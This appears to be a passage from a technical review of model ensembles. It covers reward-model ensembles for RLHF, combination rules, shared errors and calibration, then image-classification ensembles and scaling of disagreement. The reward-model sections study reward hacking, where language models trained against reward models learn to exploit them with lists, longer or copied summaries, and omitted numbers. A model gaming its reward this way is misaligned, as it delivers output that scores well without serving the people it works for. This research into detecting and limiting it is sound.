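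Optimisation exposed differences that accuracy had hidden. When an XL model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its choices 2.21 points above an average summary. Models with the same pretraining seed scored these choices 1.96 points above average, and models with a different one only 1.68. A model from the same checkpoint therefore confirms part of the first model's mistake. The following table shows how often two models picked the same response:

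| | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 summaries, same pretraining seed | 59% | 55% | 43% |
| Best of 64 summaries, different pretraining seeds | 30% | 26% | 26% |
| Best of 32 replies, same pretraining seed | 55% | 51% | 47% |
| Best of 32 replies, different pretraining seeds | 32% | 32% | 35% |

Larger reward models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint with different seeds agreed with each other less than smaller ones did. This counts against the worry that larger models change too little in fine-tuning to be worth averaging. But even at the largest size, changing the pretraining seed reduced agreement by 12 to 17 points.

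Eisenstein and colleagues had pairs of reward models rank the summaries that a language model wrote at different stages of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between the models fell as training went on, especially when the penalty λ was small. It was lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds than for pairs with the same pretraining seed.

### Putting rewards on a common scale

The rewards of separately trained models are not directly comparable. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to a model's rewards for every response to a prompt leaves its predictions and its training loss unchanged. Each ensemble member can end up with a different offset, so some ways of combining rewards give arbitrary results.

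Suppose member 1 gives responses A and B rewards of 3 and 0.5, while member 2 gives them 0 and 1. The minimum reward is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so a cautious developer would choose B. Adding 10 to both of member 2's rewards wouldn't change its preferences, but the minimum would become 3 for A and 0.5 for B, so the developer would choose A. A has the higher mean in both cases, because an offset raises both responses' averages equally. Offsets can also distort the median and the standard deviation.

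Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty to the training loss:

0.01 × (r(A) + r(B))²

It pulls the two rewards towards opposite sides of zero without favouring either response. The factuality models don't need it, because each of their labels applies to a single summary.

With the rewards on a common scale, they compared the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. Rules such as the last two are deliberately pessimistic, since a response gets a lower reward if the members disagree about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several such rules from one formula:

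combined reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β) over the members)

For rewards of 2, 2 and −1, this gives 0.90 when β is 10, 0.00 when β is 1, and −0.89 when β is 0.1. The result approaches the mean (here 1) as β grows and the minimum (−1) as β shrinks. The first two terms of a series expansion give the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which is another common rule.

The choice of rule mattered little. When XL models with different pretraining seeds selected the best of 64 summaries, the four rules' win rates ranged from 88.3% for the minimum to 90.0% for the mean. (The win rate is the share of prompts on which an evaluator prefers the selected response to one from the unoptimised language model.) When the members shared a checkpoint, the best rule reached 87.3%. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, also found no rule that clearly beat the mean. Their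 five evaluators chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and the alternatives did so for 7.5% to 10.8%. This is a weak test, because only 3% of the answers, all written by a small language model, were correct.

### What the ensembles gained

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five in two ways, either from one checkpoint with five fine-tuning seeds or from five checkpoints. The evaluator was T5-XXL, a larger reward model fine-tuned on the same preference data. These are the win rates for best-of-n selection with the mean reward:

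| | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, base | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, large | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, XL | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, base | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, large | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, XL | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Both kinds of ensemble beat the average single model in every row, and the five pretraining seeds always did best. The ensembles with a shared checkpoint achieved about 40% of the larger gain on summaries and between 50% and 70% of it on dialogue. A shared checkpoint therefore weakened these ensembles considerably but did not make them useless. Architecture, training method and preference data were the same for all members, so none of these can explain the difference. (The pretraining seed changed both the starting weights and the sample of text,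 so the experiment can't tell which of them mattered more.)

Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the reward model than best-of-n selection does. The next table shows T5-XXL's average reward for dialogue replies after training against base-size reward models. A smaller λ lets the language model move further from where it started:

| λ | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
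|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The three gave nearly equal results when the penalty was strong. As the penalty weakened, training against a single reward model soon made the replies worse. The decline came latest with the ensemble of five pretraining seeds, but its result eventually fell from 1.75 to 1.22, so the ensemble delayed reward hacking without preventing it.

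Larger reward models were harder to exploit. With XL models and λ = 0.01, dialogue replies scored 2.25 after training against one model, 2.56 with five fine-tuning seeds and 2.65 with five pretraining seeds. On summaries the rewards were 1.73, 2.36 and 2.37, in the same order, so varying the pretraining seed added almost nothing there. However, runs with the same λ can end up at different distances from the starting model. Eisenstein and colleagues plotted reward against that distance and concluded that different pretraining seeds consistently gave the better trade-off.

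T5-XXL was trained on the same preferences as the ensemble members and might make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation for the XL models with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on these preferences. Ensembles again beat single models. For best-of-n selection, the advantage of different pretraining seeds was significant on summaries but not on dialogue. The PaLM 2 evaluation also showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the T5-XXL evaluation had, which suggests that an evaluator trained on the same preferences can miss it.

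On the factuality task, ensembles helped little and the pretraining seed made almost no difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every reward model rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

None of these experiments measured ECE after optimisation. They show that averaging led to better choices under shift, but not that the pooled preference probabilities stayed calibrated.

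### Errors that no ensemble removed

Short summaries were one of several tricks that worked on every ensemble member. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked how the language models' responses changed during reinforcement learning against large-size reward models with different pretraining seeds:

- In dialogue, the share of replies written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the replies in the preference data had that format.
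- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factuality became shorter and left out numbers.

People slightly preferred longer summaries in the training data, and the reward models all extrapolated this preference to summaries far longer than any they had seen. As a result, they all gave those summaries high scores. This contradicts the usual argument for ensembles, which is that members will disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

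As in the earlier epidemic example, disagreement can't reveal an error that all members share. Suppose that five reward models each have an independent error with a variance of 1. By the formulas of Afrin and Shihab, the expected variance among their rewards is 0.8, whether or not they also share an error. But the error of their average reward has a variance of 0.2 without a shared error and 1.2 with a shared error whose variance is also 1. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared error can't be identified from the rewards alone. If every member gives long summaries one extra point, the rewards look exactly as they would if long summaries really were one point better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or answers that a program can check.

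Choosing from more responses makes the ensemble members' shared error matter more. Afrin and Shihab prove that, for normally distributed errors, the highest-scoring of K responses is on average at most 2√(2v log K) worse than the best one, where v is the variance of the average reward's error. The bound grows slowly with K, and adding members can't reduce v below the variance of the shared error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly shows that, in reinforcement learning, a growing ensemble of unbiased reward models leads towards the best possible language model, but an ensemble with a shared bias leads towards the one that is best according to that bias.

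The shared part of the error can be large. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests on real evaluators, four models reduced the variance of the error only as much as about 1.5 independent models would. That lowers the standard deviation by 18%, whereas four independent models would halve it. The true reduction may be larger, because they measured errors against another learned model, and any mistake by that model looks like an error that all four share.

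### Reward models from different developers

Varying the pretraining seed makes ensemble members differ modestly, since they still share an architecture and a pretraining corpus. Reward models built on different developers' language models should differ more. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on two base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. They then scored every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively higher rewards to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love".

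With one dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With another dataset, about 100,000 preferences were enough to remove most of it, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that much training. The members of an ensemble that all start from Llama would therefore tend to share Llama's leaning and not disagree about it, whereas the members of a mixed ensemble would disagree. Christian and colleagues did not build ensembles, and neither leaning is clearly an error.

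Even a mixed ensemble can become unreliable when a model is trained to maximise its score. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model to solve school mathematics problems. The reward was the average log probability that four language models from different developers gave to "Yes" when evaluating a solution. The averaged reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. One of the four evaluators was the model in training, and none was a reward model fine-tuned on preferences, so this is only indirect evidence about mixed ensembles of reward models.

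### Acting on the disagreement

Disagreement can still protect against errors that members don't share. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, fine-tuned ten reward models from the same Gemma checkpoint with the same data and settings, and found that they gave the same response widely varying rewards. They used this variation to adjust the penalty in reinforcement learning. For each response, training maximised

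mean reward − σ² × log(current probability / starting probability)

Here σ² is the variance of the ten rewards. The usual objective applies the same penalty to every response, whereas this one applies a small penalty when the ten rewards are close and a larger one when they differ.

GPT-2 was trained eighty times with each objective, and the results were scored with a larger reward model. With the ordinary penalty, 29% of the runs ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 5% when the penalty depended on the variance of the reward estimates. Using the variance therefore made the outcome more reliable, but the average reward was statistically the same (0.31 and 0.34). The theory behind the method assumes that reward errors average zero and are independent across responses, which rules out a shared bias toward long answers.

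More elaborate uncertainty estimates have not clearly improved on simple ensembles. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model on the same data: several output networks on a frozen language model, several LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout, and a Bayesian final layer. It reports an ECE below 0.1 for all four, with two sizes of Qwen model, on a benchmark of preference pairs from outside the training data. No method was consistently best at being confident when right and unsure when wrong. The base model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method, and the methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been fine-tuned as a reward model.

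The benchmark's responses did not come from a language model optimised against these reward models, so the calibration result provides little evidence about calibration under the shift that causes reward hacking.

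## Image classification and segmentation

The results of image experiments are mostly consistent with the reward-model results. Ensembles whose members share a checkpoint improve accuracy, and ensembles built from several checkpoints usually improve it more. The image experiments also help answer whether to fit a temperature before or after averaging when the data will shift, and how different fine-tuning can make the members before it damages them. The text experiments left both questions open.

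### Eight tasks and 420 classifiers

The widest comparison of calibration under natural shifts is *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, which covers eight tasks:

| Dataset | Task | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 categories of animal | Other kinds of the same animals |
| Entity30 | 30 broad categories | Other kinds of the same things |
| iWildCam | 182 labels for camera-trap photographs | New locations |
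| DomainNet | 345 categories of photograph | Clip art, infographics, paintings, drawings and sketches |
| CameLyon | Two labels for tissue samples | Hospitals that stain the tissue differently |
| CXR | Healthy or diseased chest X-rays | Another archive, with other scanners and patients |
| RETINA | Five grades of diabetic eye damage | Other countries and cameras |
| EMBED | Four grades of breast density | Other mammography scanners |

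On each dataset, the researchers trained six network designs from random weights and fine-tuned four large pretrained image models (DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE). They also fine-tuned a fifth, BioMedCLIP, on the four medical datasets. They repeated every combination with five training losses, which gave 420 classifiers. They built each ensemble from three randomly drawn classifiers, either all trained from scratch or all fine-tuned.

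With 420 classifiers in total, there is only one for each combination of dataset, loss and starting model. Three ensemble members fine-tuned with the same loss must therefore have come from three different pretrained models. The results support ensembles that mix pretrained models, but they can't show how well an ensemble works when its members start from the same checkpoint.

In the study's graphs, ensembles had a lower ECE and a lower Brier score under shift than their average member. This was true for both fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch, with every calibration method tested. The Brier score improved more clearly, but the lower ECE is more informative because averaging predictions doesn't guarantee it.

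Fine-tuned ensembles were far better calibrated than ensembles trained from scratch. Much of this difference comes from pretraining, since single fine-tuned models were also better calibrated. The same transformer design was better calibrated when it started from DINOv2's weights than from random ones, so model size doesn't explain the difference.

### Temperature scaling when the data will shift

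Fredsgaard and Schmidt's results favoured fitting one temperature to the whole ensemble. In the image study, this also worked better on familiar images for five of the eight datasets. But on shifted images, calibrating each member before averaging consistently gave lower ECE.

Averaging calibrated members makes an ensemble underconfident, which can explain both results. In the earlier example, an ensemble of calibrated members was right 82% of the time with 76% confidence. Suppose that on new images its accuracy falls to 65% and its confidence to 70%, making it overconfident by 5 points. A joint temperature that raised confidence by 6 points on the old images would also raise it on the new ones. If the increase were the same, the ensemble would be overconfident by 11 points.

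A developer who expects a shift should therefore probably calibrate each ensemble member separately and accept some underconfidence on familiar data. I am less certain of this advice when the members share a checkpoint, because one overconfident member is then less likely to dominate the average.

For single models, fitting the temperature to held-out data that included unrelated images gave the best calibration under shift. The unrelated images were photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary held-out images, and each was labelled as equally likely to belong to every category. Fitting to this mixture makes a model less confident in general. The method often made ensembles' calibration worse, on both familiar and shifted images. Averaging already lowers confidence, so the two together probably make ensembles underconfident.

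Changing the training loss involved a similar trade-off. Some members were trained with label smoothing and a reward for spreading out their probabilities. Without temperature scaling, ensembles of these members had a lower ECE and Brier score under shift on every dataset than ensembles trained with the ordinary loss. But their ECE on familiar images was higher on five datasets.

### Moving members away from a shared checkpoint

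Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, compared ensembles of five networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint with ensembles of five fine-tuned from different checkpoints. The ten checkpoints were ResNet-50 convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet from different random initializations, five with labels and five without.

On CIFAR-100, a single network pretrained without labels had an accuracy of 86.0%. An ensemble of five networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint reached 87.3%, and an ensemble of five fine-tuned from separate checkpoints reached 88.1%. The shared-checkpoint ensemble achieved 64% of the gain from using separate checkpoints, and about half of that gain when pretraining was supervised. These shares are close to those for reward models.

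They next tested whether members from one checkpoint could catch up if their weights were further apart. They started with an existing method called snapshot ensembling (SSE), which fine-tunes one model as usual and then continues training in cycles. At the start of each cycle, the learning rate jumps, which moves the weights away from their current position. The learning rate then falls gradually so that the weights settle, and the method saves the result as the next member. Higher learning rates and longer cycles move the weights further.

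With SSE, each member starts where the previous one stopped, so later members drift away from the checkpoint. StarSSE, the researchers' own variant, prevents this build-up:

1. Fine-tune one model from the checkpoint in the usual way.
2. Make four copies of the fine-tuned model and train each copy separately for one more cycle.
3. Average the predictions of the first model and the four copies.

The copies all start from the same weights, including those of the output layer, so they can differ only because of randomness in training, such as the order of the data.

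The table shows results on CIFAR-100 for networks pretrained without labels. Small cycles used a quarter of the usual learning rate. Medium cycles used twice the usual rate for SSE and four times the usual rate for StarSSE, but lasted half as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Large cycles used four times the usual rate for four times as long. Disagreement is the share of test images on which two members choose different labels, divided by the error rate of the less accurate member.

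| How members differ | Average member's accuracy | Disagreement | Ensemble's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuning, one checkpoint | 86.0% | 0.66 | 87.3% |
| SSE, small cycles | 85.9% | 0.47 | 86.6% |
| SSE, medium cycles | 85.3% | 0.72 | 87.1% |
| SSE, large cycles | 82.5% | 0.81 | 85.6% |
| StarSSE, small cycles | 86.0% | 0.39 | 86.4% |
| StarSSE, medium cycles | 85.8% | 0.72 | 87.6% |
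| StarSSE, large cycles | 83.7% | 0.82 | 86.2% |
| Separate fine-tuning, five checkpoints | 86.0% | 0.80 | 88.1% |

Moving from small to medium cycles helped both SSE and StarSSE. The members stayed in the basin around the checkpoint but spread out more inside it. With large cycles, a barrier appeared between members, higher for SSE than for StarSSE, and both ensembles got worse.

StarSSE members trained with large cycles disagreed about as much as members from five checkpoints, but their ensemble was almost two points less accurate. Disagreement therefore can't fully explain the advantage of separate checkpoints. Using separate checkpoints made members differ without making them less accurate, whereas large cycles lowered each member's accuracy. In the SSE runs, accuracy on the training images rose or stayed at its maximum as accuracy on test images fell. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude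 that the networks overfitted and lost the benefits of pretraining.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They added a penalty that kept the weights close to the first fine-tuned model. With large SSE cycles, it raised the average member's accuracy from 82.5% to 85.7% and the ensemble's from 85.6% to 87.3%. (They chose the strength of the penalty by its accuracy on the test images, which may exaggerate the benefit slightly.)

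With medium cycles, StarSSE usually beat ordinary ensembles from one checkpoint. SUN-397 is a set of photographs of 397 kinds of scene:

| Dataset and pretraining | One checkpoint | StarSSE | Five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, with labels | 85.7% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-100, without labels | 87.3% | 87.6% | 88.1% |
| SUN-397, with labels | 62.2% | 64.2% | 64.7% |
| SUN-397, without labels | 65.8% | 66.4% | 67.0% |

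StarSSE closed between 39% and 81% of the gap in these four cases. On CIFAR-10, where all the ensembles were at least 97% accurate, it was slightly worse than the ordinary ensemble in one of two comparisons.

Some of StarSSE's advantage may come from better tuning, since its settings were chosen to produce the best ensemble, while the ordinary members used the settings that suited a single model. An ensemble of ordinary members with varied learning rates, weight decay and training lengths also reached 87.6% on CIFAR-100. Varying the image distortions used in training raised StarSSE to 87.8%. For a developer with one checkpoint, using different settings for each member is a simpler way to get most of the improvement.

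Most of these results come from convolutional networks. With transformers, StarSSE clearly beat the ordinary ensemble for CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, but the two were about equal for a smaller fine-tuned transformer, Swin-T.

### StarSSE on distorted images

StarSSE lost its advantage under distribution shift. The researchers tested the CIFAR-100 ensembles on images with 19 kinds of distortion, such as noise and compression, at five strengths each. On these images, StarSSE ensembles were less accurate than ordinary ensembles from the same checkpoint. With small cycles, adding members hardly improved accuracy.

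With medium cycles and label-free pretraining, StarSSE members still disagreed more than ordinary ones (0.67 against 0.63), so low diversity does not explain the ensemble's result. However, each member was less accurate on the distorted images. When pretrained with labels, StarSSE members were as accurate as ordinary ones on clean images (84.6% against 84.5%) but slightly less accurate on distorted ones (56.8% against 57.5%). The difference on distorted images is smaller than the variation between runs, but it went the same way with both kinds of pretraining.

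Extra fine-tuning may therefore do damage that doesn't show up on test data from the training distribution. Moving the members of a text ensemble further from the checkpoint might not improve the ensemble under shift, since each member could also become less robust.

The usual argument for ensembles holds in part here, because members disagree more on unfamiliar images. Based on the figures for ordinary members without labelled pretraining, two members disagreed on roughly 9% of clean images and 26% of distorted ones. But their error rate rose slightly faster than their disagreement, from 14% to 41%, so members disagreed on a smaller share of their errors.

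Averaging the members' weights instead of their predictions produces a single model, often called a model soup, that needs only one pass per image. The soup of StarSSE members was about as accurate as their ensemble on clean images, and clearly more accurate than both that ensemble and the ordinary ensemble on distorted images. It did best among the methods that used one checkpoint. Soups work only when the members are in the same basin, and after large cycles the averaged weights gave a poor model. The researchers measured accuracy but not calibration, so it is unclear whether the soup was also better calibrated.

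### Several pretrained models and few labels

In *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) started ensemble members from different pretrained models instead of pushing them apart in fine-tuning. They used 19 tasks with only 1,000 labelled images each. Some tasks involved ordinary photographs, some medical or satellite images, and others required judging the structure of a scene, such as the distance to an object.

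Their main pool contained 15 ResNet-50s pretrained with different seeds on JFT, a Google collection of 300 million images. It also contained 244 "experts", most of which they made by training a general model for two more passes on one part of JFT. They chose an ensemble for each task in three steps:

1. Score every pretrained model without fine-tuning it. For each labelled image, find the most similar other images according to the model's internal features, and check whether they predict its label.
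2. Fine-tune the 15 highest-scoring models with four settings each, which gives 60 candidates.
3. Keep adding whichever candidate most reduces the ensemble's log loss on 200 held-out images, up to 15 members.

For comparison, they built ensembles from 60 fine-tuned versions of one general model. The table gives the average accuracy over the 19 tasks:

| Source of the differences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
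| None (one model) | 70.6% |
| Fine-tuning seeds | 74.9% |
| Image distortions used in training | 73.7% |
| Fine-tuning settings | 75.6% |
| Pretraining seeds | 76.5% |
| Experts | 76.4% |
| Pretraining seeds and experts | 76.8% |
| Pretraining seeds, experts and training distortions | 77.6% |

Ensembles that varied the pretraining seed scored 1.6 points higher than those that varied the fine-tuning seed, but only 0.9 points higher than those that varied the fine-tuning settings. All the ensembles were far more accurate than the single model. Part of that gain may come from selection, because each ensemble's members could be chosen from 60 runs, while the single model used one standard set of training choices.

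Combining different pretrained models, or experts, helped more on some tasks than on others. On ordinary photographs, varying the fine-tuning seed raised accuracy from 77.8% to 78.5%, while using experts raised it to 82.2%. On questions about the structure of a scene, varying the seed alone raised accuracy from 57.9% to 66.2%, and using experts added less than a percentage point. Experts seem to help most when one of them was pretrained on images similar to those in the task.

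Ensembles of randomly chosen pretrained models were less accurate than ensembles of models that suited the task, so differences between members were not enough by themselves. When Mustafa and colleagues fine-tuned all 244 experts with four settings each, the resulting ensembles averaged 76.2%, slightly less than the 76.4% they got by scoring the experts first. Choosing among 976 candidates with only 200 held-out images probably favoured some that scored well by chance.

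A separate test of distribution shift used models fine-tuned on the much larger ImageNet. The shifted images included artificially distorted images, cartoons, objects seen from unusual angles and video frames. An ensemble of experts was only slightly more accurate on familiar images than an ensemble built from one general model fine-tuned with different settings, but it was 2.2 points more accurate on average under shift.

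Most of the experts started from the same general model, so their pretraining was not fully separate. Brief extra training on different data may be enough to make ensemble members usefully different, with much less training than pretraining each one from scratch. However, the comparison covers only accuracy and doesn't show whether the experts' confidence was better calibrated.

### Snapshots of one adapter on crop images

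*ST-LoRA* (Farag, Hoxha and colleagues, 2026) takes all its ensemble members from one training run. The task is semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. One dataset has images of sweet peppers in a greenhouse, with labels for the background and for peppers of different colours. The other has drone images of cauliflower fields, with labels for plants and soil.

ST-LoRA applies snapshot ensembling to a LoRA adapter. It saves the adapter at the end of each learning-rate cycle and averages the snapshots' predicted probabilities for each pixel. In one network tested, a saved adapter took up 5.5 MB, compared with 432 MB for a snapshot of the whole model.

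The accuracy measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each label, the area where the prediction and the truth overlap is divided by the area that either covers, and mIoU is the average of these ratios. If a predicted pepper and the real one each cover 100 pixels and overlap on 60, the score for that pepper is 60/140, or 43%.

On familiar pepper images, ST-LoRA raised mIoU over a single model by 0.3 to 3.2 points across three network designs and reduced ECE by 25% to 62%. On cauliflower images, it reduced ECE but lowered mIoU, from 88.6% to 84.5% with one network and from 87.8% to 84.7% with another. Farag and colleagues suggest that averaging sometimes overrides confident, correct predictions. But they also think their ensemble members differed too little. Averaging near copies barely changes their predictions, so the snapshots themselves were probably less accurate than the single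 model.

Each ensemble member trained on its own combination of rotated and mirrored images, to make the members differ more. When the cauliflower images were distorted in various ways, this reduced ECE for both ST-LoRA and an ensemble of full-model snapshots. It raised ST-LoRA's mIoU but lowered the full-model ensemble's. Training on altered images can make each member more robust by itself, so the improvement may not come from diversity.

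The most detailed test under shift used the pepper images. The researchers blurred them, added noise, reduced their brightness, contrast or colour, moved them sideways, or rotated them, each at five strengths. All the distortions went beyond those in the training data. These are the results for ensembles of five snapshots, averaged over all 35 conditions and five seeds:

| | mIoU, clean → shifted | ECE, clean → shifted | Log loss, clean → shifted |
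|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots of the full model | 70.2% → 45.6% | 0.007 → 0.020 | 0.039 → 0.167 |
| ST-LoRA | 69.4% → 46.4% | 0.019 → 0.030 | 0.052 → 0.162 |

Under shift, both ensembles lost about a third of their mIoU, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. ECE rose for both but stayed low in absolute terms, probably because it is computed over all pixels and most are easy background. An ensemble can therefore have an ECE of 0.03 and still segment the peppers poorly.

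The paper is inconsistent about which ensemble was better calibrated. Its text describes ST-LoRA as the best calibrated method under nearly all the shifts, and its graphs show ST-LoRA catching up with or overtaking the full-model ensemble as the distortions grew stronger. But in the averages above, the full-model ensemble has a significantly lower ECE. A different table also lists ST-LoRA's ECE on clean images as 0.003, about a seventh of the value here. The finding that the two ensembles had similar mIoU is therefore easier to trust than any ranking of them by ECE.

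Farag and colleagues also compared the ensembles with a single model corrected by temperature scaling or one of five related methods, each fitted on 30 held-out images. Under shift, both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout generally did better than the corrected single models. This result agrees with the 2019 image experiments but differs from Xiao and colleagues' text results, where temperature scaling reduced ECE the most. However, temperature scaling was a weak baseline here because it did not improve calibration even on familiar pepper images, where ECE rose from 0.0049 to 0.0052.

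## One larger model instead of an ensemble

Running five models for every answer takes about as much compute as running one model five times the size. Most experiments have compared an ensemble with one of its members, so they show that averaging helps but not that it is the best use of the extra compute. Research on image classifiers suggests that a better single network gains as much under distribution shift as an ensemble does. In language modelling, larger single models have usually outperformed ensembles, except when training text was scarce or the test text was highly specialised.

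### Effective robustness

The method for estimating accuracy from agreement relied on a straight line between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on shifted data. In 2020, Taori and colleagues used the same line to define effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the line predicts from familiar data

A method can raise accuracy under shift and still have no effective robustness. This happens when accuracy on shifted images rises only as much as it usually does for the same gain on familiar images.

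Abe and colleagues tested whether ensembles lie above the line. They trained ten kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and others on ImageNet, all from scratch, and built ensembles of four members that differed only in their seeds. They compared these with a large collection of single networks. One of the shifted test sets was CIFAR-10.1, for which other researchers had repeated the original CIFAR-10 procedure with new images. Here are two single networks and an ensemble:

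| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-18 | 92.8% | 84.6% |
| WideResNet-18-4 (wider) | 94.3% | 86.3% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 94.3% | 86.1% |

The ensemble's accuracy on the new images was 86.1%, and a line through the two single networks predicts 86.2%, so its effective robustness was about zero. Abe and colleagues fitted their trends to many more networks and found the same for accuracy, log loss and the Brier score. Ensembles that mixed architectures also did no better than the trend predicted.

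This is compatible with the unusually good results under shift that Kumar and colleagues got by averaging pairs of standard and robust models. One model in each pair had special training for shifted data. The mixed ensembles here combined ordinary networks of similar accuracy, so no member added effective robustness.

ECE was a partial exception. Single networks' ECE on familiar images hardly predicted their ECE on shifted ones, so there is no clear trend to compare ensembles against. On CIFAR-10.1, ensembles had lower ECE than single networks that were equally well calibrated on CIFAR-10. Lower confidence could explain this. If an ensemble is slightly underconfident on familiar images and a single network is slightly overconfident, the two can have the same ECE there, but the ensemble will be less overconfident when accuracy drops.

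Averaging the four ResNet-18s also seems to help on the same images as extra width does. For every image, Abe and colleagues calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on the Brier score of one ResNet-18. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as between two ensembles or two single networks of equal quality.

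This comparison matched the wider network and the ensemble on performance but not on compute. If "4" means four times as many channels in every layer, the wider network has about 16 times as many weights as one ResNet-18, or about four times as many as the whole ensemble. The experiment shows that a single network can equal an ensemble, but it may need more compute. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a dependable way to improve a network, partly because training one network to the same standard isn't always easy.

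### Disagreement at equal uncertainty

Abe and colleagues also checked whether members' greater disagreement on unfamiliar data adds anything to the uncertainty that each member already expresses. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as

U = 1 − (sum of the squared probabilities)

which is 0 when one label gets all the probability. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

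U of the ensemble = variance of the members' predictions + members' average U

In the earlier example, three members assigned probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the correct label. Their average U is 0.36 and their variance is 0.12, which add up to the ensemble's U of 0.48.

The variance was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones. But when Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the variance was nearly the same in both sets. The difference was usually a few per cent or not statistically significant, although the members of a few ensembles disagreed noticeably more on heavily distorted images. Members disagree more on shifted data because each is less certain. A developer could therefore get much the same warning from a single network's probabilities.

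This doesn't reduce the Brier gain from averaging, but it undermines the idea that disagreement responds specially to unfamiliar inputs.

### Why wider networks disagree less

Ensemble members also disagree less as they get larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, widened a small network for handwritten digits up to 64 times and trained ensembles of ten at each width. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the members of wider ensembles disagreed less, both on digits and on pictures of clothing, which the networks had not been trained on.

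Kirsch suggests that a wide network already works like an ensemble. Each layer adds up the outputs of many units, which resembles averaging many small models. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and large groups tend to have similar averages even when their members differ. For example, suppose four models put the probability of a label at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. If the first and last form one pair and the middle two form another, both pairs average 0.6, even though the models within each pair still disagree.

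Kirsch confirmed this effect with real ensembles by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of different sizes. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, they disagreed less with each other, and their disagreement became slightly less useful for distinguishing CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers.

Kirsch looked for an ensemble inside a single network by selecting ten subsets of the weights in one of the widest digit networks. Each subset still classified the training digits well, and the ten resulting models disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks. However, the selection procedure rewarded subsets for being different, so it may have created some of the disagreement. The ten models together were also worse than the original network at detecting unfamiliar images. Kirsch presents the explanation as a hypothesis, and the experiments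 don't rule out other explanations.

Disagreement did not always become a worse signal as it decreased. For the digit networks, detection of unfamiliar images improved slightly with width. Among reward models that shared a checkpoint, however, larger ones picked the same summary less often than smaller ones did. The best few of 64 summaries may have almost equal rewards, so a small difference between two models can lead them to pick different summaries.

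### Spread in larger language models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that disagreement falls as models get larger, and they compared how fast it falls with how fast the error falls. They used groups of language models with different pretraining seeds and up to 9.7 billion weights each, and pairs of similar-sized Qwen models from two generations. The models predicted the next token in web pages from August 2026, which reduced the risk that they had seen the text in training. The researchers combined the models' predictions by averaging their log probabilities.

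Some of a language model's loss is unavoidable, because a sentence can continue in many ways. Both the spread (the avoidable loss that averaging removes) and the avoidable loss that remained followed power laws in the number of weights N:

spread ∝ N^−γ, with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20

remaining avoidable loss ∝ N^−α, with α between about 0.17 and 0.33

In every family of models, α was larger than γ. In Delphi, the family with the largest models that differed only in seed, a tenfold increase in size cut the spread by 37% and the remaining avoidable loss by 53%. Averaging therefore recovers a larger share of the avoidable loss as models grow. Averaging an unlimited number of Delphi models would recover an estimated 9% of it at 0.45 billion weights and 14% at 9.7 billion, leaving about 86% even at the larger size.

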